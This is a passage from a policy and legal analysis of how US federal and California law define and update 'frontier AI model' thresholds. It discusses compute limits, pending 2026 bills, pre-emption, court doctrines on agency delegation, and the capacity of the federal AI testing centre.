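David Sacks raised the opposing worry in an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He attacked a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he described as written by Anthropic, and predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If he meant most technology companies, he was exaggerating, since few train models of that size. But he was right to expect the threshold to cover more models over time, since Kumar and Manning forecast that the number above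 10^25 will more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

An increase-only power would answer Sacks' objection quite well, because an official could raise a threshold of 10^25 as ordinary companies reached it. The power would also do less harm with that threshold than in the FRONTIER Act, because the dangerous model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would be covered from the start and stay covered unless the official raised the threshold above that amount. If Congress wants an agency to be able only to raise a threshold, the starting number has to be low enough to include the models that may become dangerous later.

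The protection is also less necessary in the July bill than it first appears, because the most expensive duties depend on the financial tests. If the official could lower the compute threshold to 3 × 10^25, a start-up that had spent $200 million on AI over three years would become a frontier developer and would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. It would not need a risk framework, an annual audit or a licensed verifier, because its spending would be far below $1 billion. A company able to train a model of that size could probably afford the lighter duties.

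Congress could protect small developers and still allow regulation of a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. It could let the official lower the threshold to a fixed minimum such as 10^25, or copy the EU and let the official designate a single model after publishing evidence about its capabilities. Designation seems better for the example above, because it would not also regulate harmless models of the same size.

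It would also limit the effect of lobbying. Under section 3(f), people could ask the official only to raise thresholds, so officials would hear from companies that wanted to leave the regulated class and would have little reason to collect evidence about models that ought to enter it. SB 53's advisory arrangement is better here because California's Department of Technology can at least recommend a lower threshold.

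Whatever the initial threshold, working out where catastrophic risk begins requires staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models within the Commerce Department, has an annual appropriation of $15 million. In their FAQ on the June draft, the sponsors proposed authorising $100 million (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

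### Federal pre-emption

Federal pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It determines whether states can correct a federal threshold that is too high.

The June draft would have broadly pre-empted state regulation of AI development. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued that Congress should not pass it in that form, but that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill narrowed pre-emption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce their general laws.

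The narrowing made little difference to thresholds, because the state frontier laws mainly perform those three functions. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The bill would have given developers a single national definition and only one set of reports to file. Ripon Advance reports that one of the bill's purposes was to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

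Without pre-emption, a federal threshold would join the three state ones, and a national developer would still have to comply with the lowest. If Congress chose 10^26 operations and California adopted 10^25, as the proposed AB 1 would, the dangerous model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would be covered in California. Under the July bill, the official could not have lowered the federal threshold, and pre-emption would probably have stopped California from applying its own, so probably only Congress could have brought the model under frontier rules on reporting and audits.

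The summary also leaves unclear whether states could regulate a model that an increase in the federal threshold exempted. Suppose the official raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, exempting a model trained with 4 × 10^26. If "frontier AI" in the pre-emption clause meant only models that the federal law covers, California could regulate the model again. If the phrase had a wider meaning, neither federal nor state frontier rules would apply to it. Congress should settle this before giving anyone the power to raise the threshold.

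The argument over pre-emption continued in the Senate, where negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days later, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund urged senators to set a strong federal minimum and let states go further. The coalition objected to trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

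By December the coalition's position had gained support, at least among the sponsors of the main proposals. Hashim and colleagues call the lack of pre-emption of stronger state laws a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. A federal definition could still influence the states. If Congress enacted a threshold of 10^26, SB 53's instruction to align with federal definitions would give California's advisers a new reason not to recommend 10^25, though the legislature could adopt it anyway.

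### The proposals of late 2026

The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much power the government would have over a covered model.

| Proposal | Powers over covered models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
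| FRONTIER Act, July text | Temporary emergency orders, with outside verification for the largest developers | Introduced on July 23 and referred to House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Put forward by Trahan, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release, with testing by independent organisations | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff on December 3 |
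| SAFE AI Act | Binding safety standards, government evaluators inside companies and a power to block release | Discussion draft published on December 2 |

The dates for Schiff's bill and the draft SAFE AI Act come from congressional news releases carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three new proposals with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

Hashim and colleagues compare these powers but give no compute threshold for any of the three and do not discuss who could revise the definitions. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes her as calling the SAFE AI Act "built to adapt as the technology changes", but does not explain whether the definition would adapt or only the duties. The increase-only clause in the July FRONTIER Act is also little guide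 to the revised version, since Trahan has already changed the pre-emption rules and Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor.

Mistakes in the definition would do more harm under these proposals than under a disclosure law such as SB 53. The developer of a harmless model covered by SB 53 has to publish an unnecessary report, whereas under the MONITOR Act it could not release the model without approval. A dangerous model just below the MONITOR Act's threshold, wherever that is set, would need no approval. The MONITOR Act therefore has a greater need than SB 53 for a way to broaden or narrow the definition, and for limits on whoever changes it.

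The draft SAFE AI Act would give an agency considerable power even if the definition of a frontier model were fixed. CAISI could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", according to Hashim and colleagues. Compute is one of those inputs. If the Act also used compute to define a frontier model, a developer facing a tight limit could try to make progress with efficient models below the threshold. CAISI could keep tightening the limit, but it would not apply to models outside the definition.

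None of the proposals is close to becoming law. The U.S. House sent the July FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

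Even after enactment, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, though its emergency powers would start almost immediately. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could by then match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 2 × 10^25, and stay below a threshold that seemed right when the bill was signed.

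## What US courts allow agencies to define

Congress can still let a federal agency define covered models and update the definition if the statute clearly grants that power and gives the agency some guidance. Leaving the power implicit has become riskier. Since 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and under the major questions doctrine they require clear authorisation for agency powers of great economic or political significance. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but courts very rarely strike down a statute on that ground.

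### Unclear statutes after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, federal judges reviewed agencies' readings of statutes with a two-step test from a 1984 case, *Chevron*. They first asked whether Congress had answered the precise question at issue. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept the agency's answer if it was reasonable, even if they would have read the statute differently.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to decide questions of law, and the majority concluded that judges must therefore find the best reading themselves. An ambiguity doesn't show that Congress wanted an agency to resolve it, because Congress may simply have failed to foresee the question. Judges can still give weight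 to an agency's view if it is thorough, consistent and well reasoned, especially where it rests on facts the agency knows well.

Suppose a federal statute imposes testing duties on "the most capable general-purpose models" and assigns enforcement to the Commerce Department. The department issues a rule defining these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under *Chevron*, a developer challenging it would have had to show that the rule was unreasonable. Now the developer only has to persuade a judge that another reading is better, such as one based on benchmark scores.

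*Loper Bright* also makes it harder for an agency to update a definition by reinterpreting the statute. Under *Chevron*, an agency could replace one reasonable reading with another as technology changed. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court repeated that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. The department could still argue in 2030 that different models had become "the most capable" and that 10^25 was now the right threshold, but a judge would decide whether the statute's words allowed that.

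### The small electric motor

A dispute about electric motors shows how much *Chevron* could help an agency. In 2010 the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that no motor above 1 horsepower was small and that the limit was lower for some designs.

The statutory definition had two parts, separated by a comma. The motor had to be a certain type of "NEMA general purpose" motor (NEMA is the trade association). The manufacturer also had to build it in one of a range of frame sizes "in accordance with" a standard NEMA published in 1987. That standard's tables listed small motors only up to 1 horsepower.

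In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy*, a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2011 by two votes to one. The majority found that the reference to the 1987 standard settled the frame size but did not clearly incorporate the horsepower tables. It accepted the department's reading as reasonable because manufacturers advertised motors of up to 3 horsepower in those frames as general-purpose in their catalogues. The dissenting judge thought the standard governed the whole definition, and cited a congressional report that described the motors as having "less than one horsepower".

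To win in 2011, the association had to show that the statute unambiguously ruled out the department's reading, whereas today it would only have to show that its own reading was better. The department could argue that its power to set standards for small electric motors implied a power to define them, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says this argument would probably be less likely to succeed than the *Chevron* argument was.

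The department might still win on the text. The majority thought the grammar strongly supported the department, and noted that the same act set an explicit horsepower range for larger motors. But the department would lose some flexibility. The majority deliberately left open whether the department could later regulate enclosed motors, which count as general-purpose only under newer versions of the industry standard. A court deciding that question now would have to choose one meaning, and the department could not later adopt the other.

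Agencies could lose even under *Chevron*. In 2013, the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to defer when the same department tried to regulate decorative fireplaces as "direct heating equipment" under the same energy law. Agencies can also win without deference. In March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court rejected a broad challenge to a 2022 rule that treated some kits for assembling guns at home as "firearms" under a 1968 statute. The justices interpreted the statute themselves and decided that it covered at least some of the kits.

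### Express and implied delegation

Some people read *Loper Bright* to mean that Congress must now write every definition itself. *Defining Technologies of Our Time*, an Aspen Digital guide (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), tells lawmakers in its introduction to get definitions right in the statute because "they can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies".

In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court noted that Congress has often given an agency "the authority to give meaning to a particular statutory term". One of its examples is a law that requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the commission. When Congress delegates in this way, the agency chooses the definition, and judges work out the limits of its power and check that it reasoned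 properly within them.

Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that courts should still respect such delegations. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) report that some readers noticed two paragraphs in the decision that left agencies more discretion than the rest of the opinion suggested. The guide is right that drafting matters more now, since Congress can no longer count on courts to treat an ambiguity as permission for an agency to resolve it.

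Congress makes an express delegation when it tells an agency to define a term. A delegation is implied when a court infers it from the agency's other powers. The table applies this distinction to four possible federal laws.

| Wording of the statute | Who decides which models it covers |
|---|---|
| Duties apply to a "frontier model, as defined by the Secretary by regulation" | The Secretary, within the limits of the statute |
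| Duties apply above "the number of operations that the Secretary sets by regulation" | The Secretary chooses the number but cannot change the metric |
| The Secretary "shall set testing standards for frontier models", with no definition | A court, unless it finds an implied power to define the term |
| Duties apply above 10^26 operations, with no power to change the number | Congress |

The third law resembles the statute in the motor case. Agencies and developers could argue for years about whether the law contained an implied power. *Loper Bright* gives limited help with such cases. According to an essay on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the cases and statutes cited in the decision's delegation passage offer less guidance than lawyers had hoped.

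Capability descriptions can cause the same problem. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses a hypothetical federal law with the May 2024 wording of SB 1047, which covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Suppose the enforcing agency calculates that 4 × 10^24 operations are enough to reach that performance by 2027 and publishes that number as the new threshold. If the law doesn't authorise the agency to set a number, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model falls short of the 2024 standard. The agency's calculation would be useful evidence, but it might not bind the court.

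### Clear authority for major decisions

The Supreme Court's latest important ruling on the major questions doctrine is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), which held that a 1977 emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports does not let him impose tariffs. Six justices agreed, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. The case therefore adds little binding law on major questions, though earlier majority rulings still apply.

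Roberts's opinion illustrates what makes judges suspicious. The government relied on vague words, no president had used the law for tariffs in almost 50 years, and trillions of dollars were at stake. Roberts compared the case with earlier ones where the Court refused to find a large power in modest language. Permission to "waive or modify" rules on student aid did not allow the government to cancel $430 billion in loans, and a duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not support a vaccine mandate for 84 million people.

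Roberts also rejected the argument that judges should read emergency laws more generously. He refused to make a foreign affairs exception for tariffs but did not rule one out for other powers. An agency defending a broad AI definition on national security grounds could try to argue for such an exception, but it would be unwise to depend on getting one.

Whether a covered-model definition raises a major question depends largely on the duties attached to it. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 5,000 hours a year that the Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to take would cost:

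5,000 × $200 = $1 million

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court struck down a power plant rule that involved billions of dollars in compliance costs. A definition that only triggers reports is therefore unlikely to raise a major question. A definition that determines which models need government approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would require, is much more likely to raise one. The same statutory phrase could be clear enough to support a reporting rule but too vague to support a licensing rule.

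### How much guidance an agency needs

The nondelegation doctrine limits what power Congress may delegate, even when the statute's wording is clear. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court (2025) described the usual test as whether Congress has made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power. Statutes have failed this test only twice, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of certain oil without giving any criterion for the decision. The other let him approve codes of conduct for entire industries with almost no standards to guide him.

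The 2025 case is encouraging for those who want agencies to update definitions. It concerned a fund that subsidises communications services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress defined the services as "an evolving level" that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must set periodically as technology advances. The FCC must consider whether a service is essential, whether most residential customers have it and whether companies are deploying it in public networks. It must also keep the services affordable.

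The justices upheld the scheme 6–3. The challengers wanted a numerical limit on how much the commission could raise from phone companies, but the majority thought requiring one would produce absurd results. Under that rule, a law letting the commission collect up to $5 trillion would be constitutional, while a law with strict criteria but no number would not.

By the same reasoning, a frontier AI law doesn't need to contain a number such as 10^26. It could describe the models it aims to regulate and leave the threshold to an agency. The more power the definition carries, the more guidance the law must give the agency. The Supreme Court contrasted decisions that affect the whole economy with narrow technical ones, such as how to define the "country elevators" that store grain. A definition used for a licensing scheme would need more guidance than one used for an annual survey.

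The guidance also has to constrain the agency. The telecommunications law told the FCC to "consider" certain criteria, but the majority treated them as requirements because they were part of the definition of the services. An AI law that listed factors, such as the views of industry and academics, for an agency to weigh as it liked would offer less protection. Requiring every covered model to meet a condition, such as being able to help substantially with a listed harm, would be safer.

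Congress should also be careful about letting private evaluators make the final decision. The FCC relies on a private company to prepare financial estimates, and the majority accepted this because the company only gives advice. An AI agency could ask outside testers to score models, as long as the agency itself sets the score at which a model is covered.

The doctrine may become stricter. SCOTUSblog reports that Gorsuch, in his 2025 dissent, questioned whether the intelligible-principle test works and urged the Court to take other limits more seriously. In a 2019 dissent, he had argued that Congress must make the important policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. But the 2025 dissenters were two votes short of a majority. *FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025)*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the decision, describes "another bad year for nondelegation". An analysis on Notice &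 Comment suggests that the justices have less need for a stricter test now that they have ended *Chevron* deference and developed the major questions doctrine. For now, an agency's definition is more likely to fail because a court reads the statute narrowly than because it rules the statute unconstitutional.

### A compute threshold replaced after ten years

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* tests these doctrines on a harder case, a hypothetical licensing law worded like President Biden's 2023 order. Congress passes the law in 2027, letting the Commerce Department define the "set of technical conditions" that make a model a frontier model and update them as needed. The department sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and changes only that number for the next ten years.

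Suppose that in 2037 a new kind of AI system becomes dangerous after only 10^23 training operations. The department replaces the compute threshold with a test of how much a model helps a non-expert make a biological weapon. Under the new test, 400 companies need a licence for the first time, and one of them sues.

The company could first argue that a test score is not a "technical condition". Congress expressly let the department choose the conditions, but a court would decide what the phrase covers. The company would say that in 2027 the phrase meant properties a developer can count, such as operations or parameters. The department would reply that a test with a fixed method and pass mark is also technical. The department probably has the better argument if its test is precise, but its case would be much weaker if its rule covered any model that officials considered dangerous.

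The company's strongest argument is the major questions doctrine. It could point to ten years of compute thresholds, 400 newly licensed companies, and a phrase that sounds like an engineering detail. The department would answer that Congress told it to update the conditions and did not limit it to compute. Both arguments are reasonable, but the paper warns that a court inclined towards deregulation might find the phrase too unclear to support a wider licensing scheme based on less objective criteria.

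The company could also argue that "as needed" provides no intelligible principle. That argument would probably fail if the rest of the law explained which dangers the licences were meant to prevent. If it succeeded, the department would lose its power to set any threshold, including the original one.

The department would also have to justify its decision with evidence that compute no longer identified dangerous models and that the new test did, and it would have to answer serious objections from the public comments. Judges are more deferential on this question, because under the Administrative Procedure Act they can reject policy choices only if they are arbitrary or lack proper reasons. An agency that had done its research should win this part of the case.

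If the company won because the statute didn't authorise the test, the court would normally strike down the new rule, and the compute threshold would apply again. Large, well-understood models would still need licences, while small dangerous ones would not. In her dissent in the 2022 power plant case, Kagan argued that Congress had written the Clean Air Act broadly to keep it from becoming outdated in this way.

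### Wording that reduces the risk

Congress could make most of these challenges harder to win by stating what the agency may do. The table gives sample wording for the licensing law.

| Wording of the statute | Argument it weakens |
|---|---|
| "The Secretary shall by regulation define 'covered model'" | Congress left the definition to the courts |
| "and may raise, lower or replace any threshold in the definition" | The Secretary may adjust the number but not the metric |
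| "using training compute, measured capabilities or another measure of risk" | A capability test is not a technical condition |
| "A covered model requires a licence even if it falls below every earlier compute threshold" | Congress never clearly authorised licences for small models |
| "The definition shall cover only models that could substantially help cause a harm listed in section 2" | The Secretary has no intelligible principle to follow |

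A statute should name capability tests explicitly, because judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those listed. If a law mentioned "training compute, parameters and other technical conditions", a company could argue that the last phrase covers only quantities that can be counted, as compute and parameters can.

The Institute for Law & AI paper warns that a very broad grant would let unelected officials decide which models to regulate and might raise nondelegation concerns. The sample wording deals with this by giving the Secretary a wide choice of measures but limiting the harms they can address. The tariff laws that Roberts praised in 2026 similarly combine explicit powers with firm limits. One allows import surcharges of up to 15% for 150 days, and others require an investigation before the president can act. An AI law could require the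 agency to publish its evidence and hold a hearing before it changes the metric.

Clear wording can also restrict an agency. Under the increase-only clause in the July FRONTIER Act, a court could easily uphold an increase or strike down a decrease.

### California's test

*Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine concern federal statutes, and California's courts have their own rules for powers granted by the state legislature. Under those rules, a delegation is invalid only if the legislature leaves fundamental policy decisions to others or fails to give adequate direction for carrying out its policy. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court approved a proposed ordinance that tied firefighters' pay in one city to the average in Los Angeles. The court reasoned that the ordinance made the basic policy choice and that Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay its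 firefighters.

California judges also distinguish between an agency making rules and an agency interpreting statutes. If the legislature has given the agency power to make a rule, they ask whether the rule is within that power and reasonably necessary for the law's purpose. If the agency is only explaining what a statute means, they decide the meaning themselves and give the agency's view whatever weight it deserves. California law was therefore already similar to what federal law became after *Loper Bright*.

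Both of the updating powers that California abandoned would probably have passed the state's delegation test. In SB 1047, the legislature itself chose the duties, the harms and the cost floor, and told the agency what to consider when it set the compute threshold. The July 2025 text of SB 53 required the attorney general to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier. The test did not require legislators to remove that power, as they did two months later.

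## Predictability, expertise and accountability: the arguments for each side

Supporters of fixing the definition in statute argue that developers need a stable threshold, that elected legislators should decide who bears heavy duties, and that an agency may expand its own authority or give in to pressure. Supporters of agency updating reply that an agency can develop more expertise than a legislature, must explain its decisions publicly, and can adjust the threshold in small steps. They add that companies lobby legislators too.

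The strength of these arguments depends a good deal on the agency. The expertise argument assumes that the agency has experts, and the US agency that several proposals would rely on has a budget of about $10 million a year and no permanent head.

### Precision and authorship are separate questions

Both legislatures and agencies can either set a precise number or leave room for discretion. Kaplow's economic analysis *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) helps to show why, by distinguishing laws by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets much of it afterwards, when a judge or official applies the law to what someone did. A list of chemicals that factories may not release into the water is a rule. A ban on releasing "hazardous substances" is a standard if a court decides later which substances were hazardous.

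Rules can be more detailed than standards, though people often assume the opposite because a judge applying a standard could in principle consider everything. Kaplow points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) that tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if a court simply asked it how much someone should pay.

Neither distinction settles who should write the law. AI policy already has examples of all four combinations of precision and author:

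| | Written by a legislature | Written by officials |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | SB 53: more than 10^26 operations | Commerce's 2024 proposal: more than 10^26 operations, with rules for counting them |
| Vague | EU AI Act: capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | The White House's 2026 framework, according to Axios' sources: closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk |

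A developer that wants a clear line should therefore ask for a numerical threshold, whoever sets it. A legislator who distrusts agencies gains little by enacting a vague definition, because an agency or a court will then have to decide which models it covers.

Kaplow's analysis also helps with the choice between a number and a description. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. In a simplified version of the comparison, a rule is cheaper overall when:

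n > (W_rule − W_standard) / (A_standard − A_rule)

The total cost of a legal definition is the cost of writing it plus the cost to developers of working out whether it covers each model. Suppose a precise definition costs $5 million to write and $20,000 per model to check, while a vague one costs $500,000 to write and $200,000 per model to check. The precise definition is cheaper overall if developers have to check more than 25 models ($4.5 million / $180,000).

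Those costs are invented, but the formula shows a problem with numbers that go out of date. The writing cost recurs at every revision, so n counts only the models that developers check between revisions. With a few dozen models near the frontier each year, savings on legal costs alone don't justify revising an elaborate rule very often.

There is a second benefit, though. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply, before they act, what it requires. This matters a great deal to a company that commits hundreds of millions of dollars before it has a model to test.

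A vague statute can provide some predictability if officials explain how they will apply it. In Kaplow's example, if everyone knows that judges will rely on a government study of hazardous substances, the standard works almost like a rule. An agency could make "the most capable models" similarly predictable by publishing the benchmark scores it associates with that phrase.

### A stable line for developers

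Supporters of fixed definitions argue that the threshold belongs in the statute because this helps companies plan. Companies choose a model's size, reserve computing power and hire testers many months before release, so they need to know which duties will apply when they finish. A threshold in a statute changes only when a legislature passes a bill, which takes time and happens in public.

Companies need predictable rules. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that when a law's scope is unclear, some companies comply with duties they don't have, and others break the law without meaning to. But fixing a definition in statute may not keep it stable. New York replaced the RAISE Act's definition about three months after the governor signed it, and in California AB 1 would lower the threshold tenfold in a single step.

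An agency with limited powers could be more predictable than that. Suppose a statute lets an agency change the threshold once a year by no more than a factor of two. Starting from 10^26 operations, the lowest thresholds it could set are:

after one review: 5 × 10^25

after two reviews: 2.5 × 10^25

A company planning a model of 4 × 10^25 operations would know that the agency could not regulate it before the second review. A legislature can't make a similar promise, because a later legislature could change the law.

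The best reply is that delegation adds a second source of change without removing the first. The legislature could still amend the statute the day after the agency's review, so a company would have to follow both, though regular updates would probably reduce the pressure for abrupt amendments. The planning argument therefore supports limiting how an agency may change a threshold more strongly than it supports denying the agency that power.

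An unchanged threshold can also surprise a company that has never thought of itself as a frontier developer and crosses it only because computing has become cheaper.

### Who should impose the duties

The definition of a regulated model determines which companies must publish documents, hire auditors or, under some proposals, wait for permission to release a product. One argument for fixing that definition in statute is that, in a democracy, voters should be able to remove the people who make such decisions, and agency officials don't stand for election.

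*Legal Considerations* adds that passing a statute takes a lot of effort but gives the threshold democratic legitimacy and more protection from legal challenge. A company can ask a court to strike down an agency's threshold because the agency exceeded its powers or gave poor reasons, but it can't challenge a statute on those grounds.

Defenders of delegation can answer that legislators have already made the political decision once they name the dangers and tell an agency to find the models that pose them. Legislators can also overrule the agency later. The strength of this answer depends on what the law leaves the agency to decide. If a law covers models that could substantially help a non-expert make a biological weapon, the agency mostly has to establish facts. If it covers models that pose a "significant risk", as SB 1047's final text did, the agency must also decide how much risk the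 public should accept, which is a job for politicians.

The objection also carries more weight when covered developers need a licence than when they only have to file reports.

Elections, however, are a blunt way to hold legislators to account for a technical choice like a revenue threshold, and an agency's procedure gives the public more to examine. When California's legislators raised the revenue test in SB 53 to $500 million, they didn't have to show why that was better than $300 million. A voter who disagreed would have had to weigh the threshold against schools, taxes and every other issue at the next election. An agency making the same change through notice and comment would have had to publish a draft, answer significant objections and give reasons that a court could review.

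Critics reply that a public record mostly helps the people with time to use it. A company with a legal department can file a 40-page comment on how to count training operations, but a parent worried about AI probably won't. And an agency that works in secret leaves no public record, as the classified hacking test under President Trump's order illustrates.

### Agencies and their own reach

When officials set the threshold for the models they regulate, lowering it brings more companies under their authority and gives them a reason to ask for more staff and money. If officials want these things, they will tend to lower the threshold, so the power to set it should belong to someone else.

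Andreessen Horowitz expressed a version of this worry about SB 1047's proposed regulator. The worry is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. US officials repeatedly raised the supercomputer limits, and the European Commission hasn't used its power to change the EU's threshold. An overworked agency also has a reason to keep the number of regulated models small, because each one adds reports to read and tests to run.

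In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments sent to the group while it was finishing its advice, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest that legislators worry less about a small change to the threshold than about an agency applying the law in ways its drafters never intended. Their examples are a law on extreme risks that ends up regulating ordinary chatbots, and an update that increases the number of regulated models by several orders of magnitude.

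Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would roughly triple the class of regulated models, based on Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026. Some companies would object strongly, but a tripling is far from the open-ended expansion that Arnold and Bernardo describe.

### Lobbying and changes of government

An agency that regulates a few large companies deals with the same people repeatedly. It depends on them for information, its staff may hope to work for them, and nobody else follows its decisions as closely. It also answers to a president or governor who may want a lenient threshold, or a strict one aimed at a disfavoured company. Pressure from the companies or the executive cannot change a definition in statute until the legislature votes.

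Events at the Commerce Department's testing centre illustrate this worry. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November it had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

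The White House's involvement had been growing for months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre.

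Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told the AP that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders can't check, because the centre no longer publishes its results. If CAISSI set the threshold for covered models, outsiders would have the same trouble telling whether it had based a new threshold on its evidence or on a request from the White House.

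Legislatures are also open to lobbying. In SB 53, the higher revenue test and the removal of the attorney general's power to update the definition were both concessions to opponents. Companies can lobby an agency at every review, but the next review can reverse what they won. They need to win a concession in a statute only once, and it then stays in force until someone assembles a majority to remove it. SB 1047's cost floor would have been a lasting concession of this kind.

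Putting the agency itself into law would partly protect its mission from political turnover, and America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that Congress should authorise CAISI for this reason. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would authorise the centre and its funding. A statute would stop a president from simply abolishing the centre, but not necessarily from choosing a compliant director, unless Congress also limited the president's power to appoint and remove the director.

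### What an agency can learn

The right threshold depends on facts that legislators rarely have, such as how much compute went into recent models and what those models can do. Companies keep many of these facts secret. An agency can hire specialists, and a statute can let it demand confidential records and test unreleased models. Letting the agency set the threshold should therefore produce a better one, if the agency has the staff and access it needs.

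The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the US government to build technical capacity, says the government knows much less about AI than the industry does. Policymakers get infrequent briefings, which tend to be general and sanitised. Weeks after Anthropic released its Mythos model to selected organisations, the agency responsible for defending critical American infrastructure still had no access to it.

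Expertise would help with counting rules as well as the number. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a compute threshold leaves open:

- If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier saved version, should the developer count the lost work?
- Should it count an experimental technique that made the model no better?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does running it count as training?
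- If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, should the law cover the successor too?

A legislature can't sensibly answer these questions in advance, because the answers depend on training methods that change every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, however, that even a highly competent regulator would find training compute an increasingly poor proxy, so they don't conclude that an agency should run a compute threshold. They think their own trigger, based on a company's spending, would need fewer changes, and that legislators without technical training could follow those changes more easily.

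This is a good argument against delegating only the number but a weaker one against delegating the metric too. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado proposes that Congress direct CAISI to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that capability triggers give companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding them brings new duties. An agency can reduce that incentive by running the tests itself, so a capability-based definition requires the agency to do far more than a compute threshold does.

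A legislature can also ask for expert advice and keep the decision, as California has done. This works well when the advisers can publish their evidence, but when the crucial evidence is confidential, legislators have to trust a recommendation they can't check. The public has the same problem when an agency makes the decision, because the agency can't put confidential data in the public record that is meant to keep it accountable. The agency could publish summaries and let auditors with clearances see the rest, but some of the gain in expertise will always mean less openness.

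### CAISSI's budget and staff

The case for delegation depends on how capable the agency chosen by Congress or a state is. According to IFP, CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The AP puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart.

IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for:

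$10,000,000 / $350,000 ≈ 28 people

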